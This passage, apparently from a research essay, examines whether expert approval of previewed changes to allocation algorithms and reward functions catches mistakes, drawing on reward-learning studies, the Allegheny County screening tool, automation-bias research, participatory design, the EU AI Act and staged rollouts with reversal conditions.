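Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, automated the search for such cases. Their method, ReQueST, makes up behaviour for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe, and learns a reward function from those labels before any agent acts on it. It searches for four kinds of behaviour, each with a rough equivalent in a calling program.

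| Behaviour that ReQueST looks for | Equivalent for a preview |
|---|---|
| Several versions of the learned reward disagree about it | A woman favoured under one reading of the directive but not another |
| It has the highest predicted reward | Women at the top of the new ranking |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | Women at the bottom of the new ranking |
| It is unlike anything the person has judged | A woman with an unusual combination of traits |

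In one test, an agent had to reach a target without entering a trap. During training it started close to the target, but afterwards it started close to the trap. With ReQueST, the learned reward identified all the unsafe positions and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods learned only from behaviour in the training set-up, where the agent rarely went near the trap. They identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

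In all these tests, though, the person was a program that gave the right label every time. The results show that a search can bring hidden mistakes onto the screen, which is necessary for catching them, but the tests did not measure how often people would notice them. Reddy and colleagues also had to balance informative cases against realistic ones, because a combination of traits that no real woman has might separate two formulas perfectly but mean nothing to a health worker.

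He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, tested a related method with people. A designer sets the weights in a reward function for a simulated car so that it drives well in a few traffic scenes. The system doesn't take these weights as final. It treats them as evidence of what the designer wants, using the assumption

P(weights | true aim) ∝ exp(β × score of the resulting driving under the true aim)

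where β reflects how carefully the designer is likely to have chosen. An aim is therefore more plausible if the driving that the designer accepted scores well under it. The system then searches for a new scene in which the designer's response would remove the most uncertainty about the aim.

The ambiguous directive about "low-income and older women" could mean women who are both or women who are either. The two readings produce the same call list in a district where every low-income woman is older and every older woman has a low income, so a preview for that district can't distinguish them. If few women in a district are both, the lists differ sharply, and the manager's reaction to one of them could show which reading the manager intended.

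Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution revised their weights over four rounds, using scenes the system chose, random scenes and crowded scenes. When the researchers tried the weights elsewhere, those revised with the system's scenes produced driving that broke the fewest of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions. The experts also rated the driving in the system's scenes as worse than in the crowded ones, which suggests that the system was better at finding the weights' faults. Some of the driving they rated worst broke none of the rules. In several scenes, for example, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

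This is the best evidence here that the choice of cases affects whether people correct a formula, and it includes faults that automatic checks missed. But the experts knew their job was to improve the weights, and the study did not measure how often they objected to driving that was fine.

In two newer projects, people are told directly what a reward function seems to lack. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares such explanations with letting participants watch the robot's mistakes as they correct an arm that carries a mug. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds explanations while participants repeatedly choose between possible movements, in tasks where the reward initially leaves out something important, such as keeping away from a laptop. Both studies use real participants, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* points out that simulations cannot show whether users can act on what a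 robot tells them. A calling program could similarly display a note that the new formula ignores who shares a family phone.

### Finding side effects and making the right decision

A reviewer who spots a side effect still has to decide whether it is serious enough to stop the change. Shu (2026), in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, compared methods for predicting how people and institutions will respond to a new policy, for example by gaming it or shifting its costs onto others. The benchmark contains 96 public policies, and each method's output included a decision to implement, modify, pilot or block each one.

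| Method | Side effects found | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy memo | 36.3% | 47.9% |
| Critique in the style of a language model | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Causal-loop analysis | 78.5% | 94.8% |
| Risk register | 84.8% | 67.7% |
| Shu's simulator | 97.5% | 87.5% |

The simulator revealed the most side effects, but causal-loop analysis, which traces how effects feed back on one another, led to the right decision more often. The risk register also revealed more side effects than causal-loop analysis, but it led to the right decision much less often.

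A high catch rate can be misleading on its own. In a separate check, the simulator flagged all seven types of risk for every policy, so it missed nothing, but only 42.4 per cent of its flags were correct. When Shu limited the simulator to the two most prominent risks for each policy, 78.6 per cent of its flags were correct and it still found 74.1 per cent of the important risks.

Every method was a fixed set of rules run by a program, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a committee would do. It also favours the simulator, because the cases were coded using the same types of risk that the simulator looks for, and no outside experts checked the coding. The benchmark does support showing a manager a few flags at a time instead of dozens.

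### An experiment for allocation

An experiment could measure both rates directly. The participants should be people who would approve such changes in practice, such as program managers and senior health workers. Each would review about 20 directives, some with planted mistakes like those that language models and managers make: "either" translated as "both", a formula that omits women who use a family phone, "slightly" translated as 21 to 1, and a clear request that would do harm. For transplant professionals, one mistake could be a forecast with the fault that the lung committee missed.

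Researchers have used planted faults before. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car drove normally until a particular event made it swerve out of control, and participants had to identify the event. Some could query the car's behaviour, while others got a fixed summary.

Deciding which directives are mistaken is harder for an allocation than for a car, because one manager may accept a loss that another would reject. After each decision, the researchers would therefore show the participant the full results, including every group that lost calls, and ask whether the change was acceptable. A directive would count as mistaken if the participant then said no. Some people will defend a choice they have just made, so a random half of the participants should write down in advance which losses they would accept. Comparing the two halves would also show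 whether writing this down improves the catch rate.

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three screens: the directive and formula alone, the usual group charts, or the charts with three automatic flags and the records of ten women who would gain or lose a call. Some participants would review their own directives and others a colleague's. If the screens include summaries by a language model, a few of them should be wrong. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly asked 29 participants to predict an agent's moves and identify false statements in the explanations.

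A new screen might raise the catch rate simply by making people more suspicious. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the two effects:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The reviewer in the opening example, with rates of 60 and 20 per cent, has a sensitivity of 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. A reviewer with rates of 80 and 40 per cent also scores 1.09, and so refuses more often but is no better at telling mistaken directives from sound ones. A reviewer with rates of 80 and 20 per cent is better at this, with a score of 1.68.

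Mistakes should be rare in the experiment, perhaps two in every 20 directives, because someone who expects mistakes in half the directives will look harder than a manager does in ordinary work. The study would need about 80 reviews of mistaken directives for each screen to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 80 per cent. At two per person, that is 40 people per screen, or 120 in all, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited 70 people online for a two-group test of whether explanations help users find the cause of an agent's failure. Experienced program managers are much harder to recruit, so several nonprofits would probably have to take part.

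Participants should also give a reason whenever they stop a directive, because they can stop a mistaken one without finding the mistake. Someone who rejects the family-phone formula because the bar for older women looks short may well approve the next version with the same omission.

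## What an expert's approval can and cannot establish

When a manager approves a change after seeing its preview, the approval is a reason to trust the change only if five premises hold:

1. The forecast is accurate.
2. It displays what matters.
3. The expert notices a problem if there is one.
4. The expert is free to refuse the change and has some motive to do so.
5. The expert's judgement can stand in for that of the people affected.

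The first three premises can all fail, as the lung forecast, the single-trait charts and the reward-design experiments showed. When one fails, the approval establishes something narrower than it seems to, though the change may still be a good one.

| If this premise fails | Approval still establishes that |
|---|---|
| The forecast is accurate | the expert would accept the predicted results if they came true |
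| It displays what matters | the expert accepts the results on the screen |
| The expert notices problems | the expert saw nothing wrong |
| The expert can refuse | somebody with authority signed |
| The expert can stand in for others | the change suits the expert |

The lung committee's vote of 13 to 0 belongs in the first row, because members accepted a forecast in which type O patients gained.

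If each of the five premises held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold 59 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, and the premises are surely not independent, since an expert in a hurry is less likely to notice a problem and less likely to object to one.

### What staff caught in Allegheny County

One reason for expert review is local knowledge. A manager may know that many women in one district go to their parents' homes to give birth and borrow a phone there, which the enrolment records would not show. Review also makes a named manager accountable. If a woman stops getting calls, she or a local organisation can question that manager, who has to give a reason.

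There is also field evidence that staff can override a faulty algorithm. Call workers on the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that turned government records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. A technical fault then fed the program wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 reports.

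The workers paid attention to the tool. After it was introduced, the share they investigated of reports that belonged in the highest risk category rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while their overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. But they did not rely on the tool alone. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators' later findings support these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the underestimated group, compared with 15 per cent of the others they visited.

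The workers were worse at dismissing exaggerated risk than at catching underestimated risk. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Their sensitivity, as measured in signal detection theory, was about 0.24 for the exaggerated scores, compared with 0.78 for the underestimated ones. Both sensitivity figures are rough, because a worker could have good reasons to depart from a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

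De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the workers' access to other information. The workers had heard the call, could open the original records, and had made these decisions for years without a score. A retrospective study cannot separate these causes, and many of the displayed scores were only slightly wrong. Still, the data come from trained staff making real decisions about children, which few laboratory experiments can offer.

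A manager reading a preview is in a weaker position than the Allegheny workers, because she has no second source for most of what the forecast predicts about 2,100 women. A program can partly provide one by letting her open the records of some women who would lose calls and consult the health workers who have spoken to them. The Allegheny workers also corrected reports one at a time, apparently without recognising the fault behind the wrong scores. The manager approves a preview for everybody at once, so she has to recognise the fault itself.

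### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person in charge, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the vast majority of research finds people unable to do what these documents expect of them. People who can overrule an algorithm often accept its bad advice and reject its good advice.

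Green's second claim is that oversight rules therefore do harm. They make officials and the public comfortable with a faulty system and shift the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong match by their facial recognition system. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In Wisconsin, the state supreme court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and if it does change them, it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

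With a preview, too, the people running the program could blame a harmful change on the manager who approved it, even if the error was in the simulator. A tool that lets anybody rewrite an allocation in one sentence may also look safer than it is because an expert approves each change.

However, Green defines human oversight as judgement about a particular prediction or decision when an algorithm makes it, such as a judge's ruling on one defendant. An expert who reviews a preview judges the whole rule once, before it is adopted. This is closer to the *institutional oversight* that Green recommends instead, in which an agency must justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. A preview could be part of the written case. But approval by the manager who gave the directive is not public review, and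 no allocation program has the evidence about its reviewers that Green would require.

Green also argues that if people don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. For a preview, this means that people should not have to catch errors that software can detect. Before anyone sees a forecast, software can test it for impossible results, such as incompatible transplants or more calls than the budget allows. The lung case is strong evidence for such tests, but there is little other evidence. The tests cannot catch results that are possible but wrong, such as an overestimate of how much calls help poorer women.

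### Deference to automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People act on its wrong advice, or they miss problems because it raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. A preview creates a similar difference in effort if approving takes one click and refusing means writing a new directive. Requiring a written reason for approval would remove most of that difference.

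Other experiments found less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other, and people in both samples rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The study counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion to the algorithm, which may exaggerate it. It also did not test whether people miss problems that the machine leaves out, which is a serious gap for previews because their typical danger is a loss that no chart shows.

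Whether a study finds automation bias depends a lot on who takes part. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. In all four without it, experts did tasks that fitted their own work. Where studies did find the bias under those conditions, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other studies paid online workers, who earn more by working fast, to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

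This is reassuring about program managers, who know the work and care about the result. But the survey also notes that automation bias can be worse when the task is to predict the future, as it is with a preview. A manager cannot look up how many women will be listening in 12 weeks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging an AI they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and concludes that it is hard to help such judges effectively. A manager using a well-tested simulator is in much the same position.

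A machine's advice may also change what people prioritize, even if they don't follow it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. Similarly, a preview that opens with a chart of calls by income could lead a manager to judge a change mainly by income.

The best-supported remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people over-relied less on an AI's recommendation when asked to decide before seeing it, and Green counts this among the more promising designs. For the phone-sharing directive, the manager might first write, "I expect about 30 more calls a week to women who share a phone, mostly taken from women with their own phones, and at most 10 fewer women listening overall." The software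 would then mark every result that differs from this prediction.

Writing the limit down in advance also helps because a manager who first sees a loss of 25 listeners may decide that 25 is acceptable. That is harder to do after writing down a limit of 10. The research concerns single recommendations, though, so applying it to a forecast for a whole population is an extrapolation. The method also fails if the manager's written expectation contains the same mistake as the directive. A manager who forgot about family phones when giving the directive will probably forget them again when writing down what it should do.

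### Freedom to refuse

A manager may approve a change for reasons other than its merits. If the manager also wrote the directive, as in the design by Jain and colleagues, rejecting the change means admitting that the instruction was poor. There may be a deadline for the week's call list, or a funder may have asked for more calls to some group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve.

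Every adopted directive carries an expert's signature, whether the expert reviewed it carefully or not, so the signature doesn't show how much the review reduced mistakes. In the earlier example, review cut the share of mistaken directives among those adopted from 10 to about 5 per cent. A hurried reviewer who stops only 10 per cent of the mistaken directives and 5 per cent of the sound ones would cut it to 9.5 per cent.

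An expert's approval of a change means little if the change would have gone ahead without it. Experts are sometimes overruled, as when the OPTN's board changed the lung score even though the committee had voted unanimously against doing so.

People can also misuse the freedom to refuse. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and Green cites evidence that they were harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. A program should therefore record refusals and the reasons for them, and check who would have gained from the changes its reviewers rejected.

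A second reviewer, who did not write the directive, has no need to defend it. Suppose two reviewers each block 60 per cent of mistaken changes and 20 per cent of sound ones, as in the earlier example. If they work independently and either can block a change, together they stop 84 per cent of the mistaken changes and 36 per cent of the sound ones. Sensitivity rises from 1.09 to about 1.35, so the pair is better at distinguishing mistaken changes from sound ones, though much of the higher catch rate comes from blocking more often.

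The evidence for adding a second reviewer is thin. Allegheny County required a supervisor's agreement to close a flagged report, and staff still closed about a third of them, so the extra step did not prevent justified overrides. That figure does not measure how many errors the supervisors caught. It is also difficult to keep reviewers independent. The 13 lung committee members who voted had all seen the same faulty forecast. A second reviewer helps most if they do a different job, work from different information and decide before hearing the first reviewer's opinion.

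### Who should review

A committee of experts can study a shortlist for months, and its members know about trade-offs that a single manager rarely sees. The kidney committee asked about transport costs that no simulator covered. Health workers know why particular women stop listening, the kind of knowledge that made the Allegheny staff effective. But they also make the phone calls, so they could come to prefer women who answer. Recipients know best what a call or a transplant is worth to them, but they see little of what other people on the list lose as a result.

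These groups can disagree about what is fair even when they share the same facts. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research on dividing up tasks, in which some groups preferred random assignment because it treated everyone the same. Others wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree, and still others also wanted to consider how long each task took. In Boston, officials used software to design school start times meant to reduce racial disparities. Families objected that the schedule ignored their other needs, and the city never adopted it.

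*WeBuildAI* had the people concerned build the allocation rule. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, drive donated food to organisations that can use it. Sending a donation to the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time, but the neediest may be a long drive away. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a small model of how they would choose where donations go. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the *Borda rule*, which gives an option more points the higher each model ranks it.

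The rule shows clearly how much the choice of reviewer matters. Suppose three managers, three health workers and three mothers rank three reward functions, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second.

| | Treat everyone equally | Favour low incomes | Favour shared phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three managers | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Three health workers | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Three mothers | 0 | 3 | 6 |
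| Total | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Managers deciding alone would keep the equal weights, health workers alone would favour low incomes, and all nine together would favour women who share a phone. Even if the preview were accurate and everyone fully understood it, the choice among these three reward functions would depend on who decides.

In tests on past donations, the *WeBuildAI* algorithm distributed food more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. This is good evidence that ordinary participants can help design an allocation rule, but it comes from a single charity and historical data. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed. Somebody also has to decide how much each group's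 vote counts, which is a choice about whom to favour.

Consulting recipients has practical limits. Mothers who still listen are the easiest to reach, but a change of objective may matter most to those who have dropped out. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing. A program that revises its objective every month could not ask thousands of mothers each time. It could ask a varied group, including women who have dropped out, once a year which losses they would not accept, and check every preview against their answers. Health workers could then examine individual records, and the manager or committee could settle the remaining trade-offs.

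### A language model as the reviewer

A language model costs little and can read all 544 pairs of traits that a manager would skip. But the model that read the DLM's group breakdowns let through the formula that left out women who share a family phone. Current models are far more capable and would misread fewer tables, but they still couldn't tell from the tables what the directive's author meant.

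A model reviewing a preview would depend on the simulator, just as a manager does. *Trusting the Tool* examines a similar problem in computer security, testing whether a language model looking for software vulnerabilities relies too much on a checking tool's assurances. It also tests remedies taken from research on people, including one that requires the model to commit to an answer first. If the reviewing model also wrote the reward function, it is likely to repeat any misreading of the directive when it reviews the result.

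A model is therefore better suited to stopping changes than to approving them. It can make up an example of a woman whom the formula treats strangely, list the groups that lose most, or prompt the manager to define "older". A false alarm takes the manager a few minutes to check. If the model could approve changes alone, nobody who knows the district would look at the forecast, and the women who lost calls would have no one to hold responsible.

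### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), organisations using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

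As of December 2026, neither duty applies. Both were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This was partly because technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

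Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, but only when they are used by public authorities or those acting on their behalf. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance treats ranking people for scarce home-care hours as high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside the category if nobody uses its output to prioritise access. A European counterpart of ARMMAN's program would therefore probably be high-risk if it worked for a public authority, since its ranking decides who gets a call. A similar program run by a charity acting on its own would probably fall outside this category.

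Meeting the oversight duties would not show whether an approval is reliable. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system in use, but it does not require a preview of a new objective or a test of how many mistakes the overseers catch. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for some police and border work. The amending law also gives systems already on the market a grace period that ends if their design changes significantly. It is not clear whether a new reward function counts as a significant change. If it does, some organisations will have a reason to keep an outdated objective.

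### Limited rollout and reversal

No form of review will stop every mistaken change, so a program also needs to limit the damage from the ones it approves. It can first apply the new rule to a random part of the population and keep the old rule for the rest. ARMMAN's 2021 trial showed that this is feasible. Within a week or two, the program would see whether the calls went to the groups in the preview. It would also start to measure how those women respond, which was only an assumption in the preview.

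Small losses would take longer to find. In the example of the 1,000 mothers, moving every call to low-income mothers reduced the share of all mothers who engage from 44 to 43 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall in one week's listening, a program would need about 38,500 mothers under each rule, or nearly four months of mMitra's enrolment. Engagement among better-off mothers fell further, from 53.3 to 50 per cent, and about 3,500 of them under each rule would be enough to detect that fall. The program should therefore decide beforehand which groups to examine. A partial rollout is harder with organ allocation, because patients under the old and new rules would compete for the same donors.

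Monitoring has to lead to action. Article 26 will require organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but it sets no threshold, and people who have just adopted a policy can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad month. The one-year limit on the 2026 lung amendment forces another decision, but a preset condition for reversal can take effect sooner.

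The lung committee planned to monitor transplants by blood type, and it could have added a condition that type O's share must not fall below 40 per cent. That share was 45.8 per cent before the change and averaged 35.4 per cent over the next three months. At about 260 transplants a month, a monthly check would have had about a 94 per cent chance of detecting the drop in the first month. If nothing had changed, the check would have raised a false alarm in about 3 per cent of months, or a roughly 30 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Requiring two low months in a row would have cut that yearly chance to about 1 per cent but delayed the response by a month. Even with that delay, the committee would have known by May instead of July, if the data arrived promptly.

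Such rules rest on cases like this one and on arithmetic, not on experiments. They also need to run longer than the first few months, because people adjust. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions when a risk tool was introduced and then drifted back toward their old habits.

The condition should also specify what happens when it is met, because going back to the old policy is not always the best response. The old lung rules gave type O patients more transplants but did less for the most urgent patients of every blood type. A committee that had prepared a second set of blood type points could have switched to it in May and kept the rest of the new policy.
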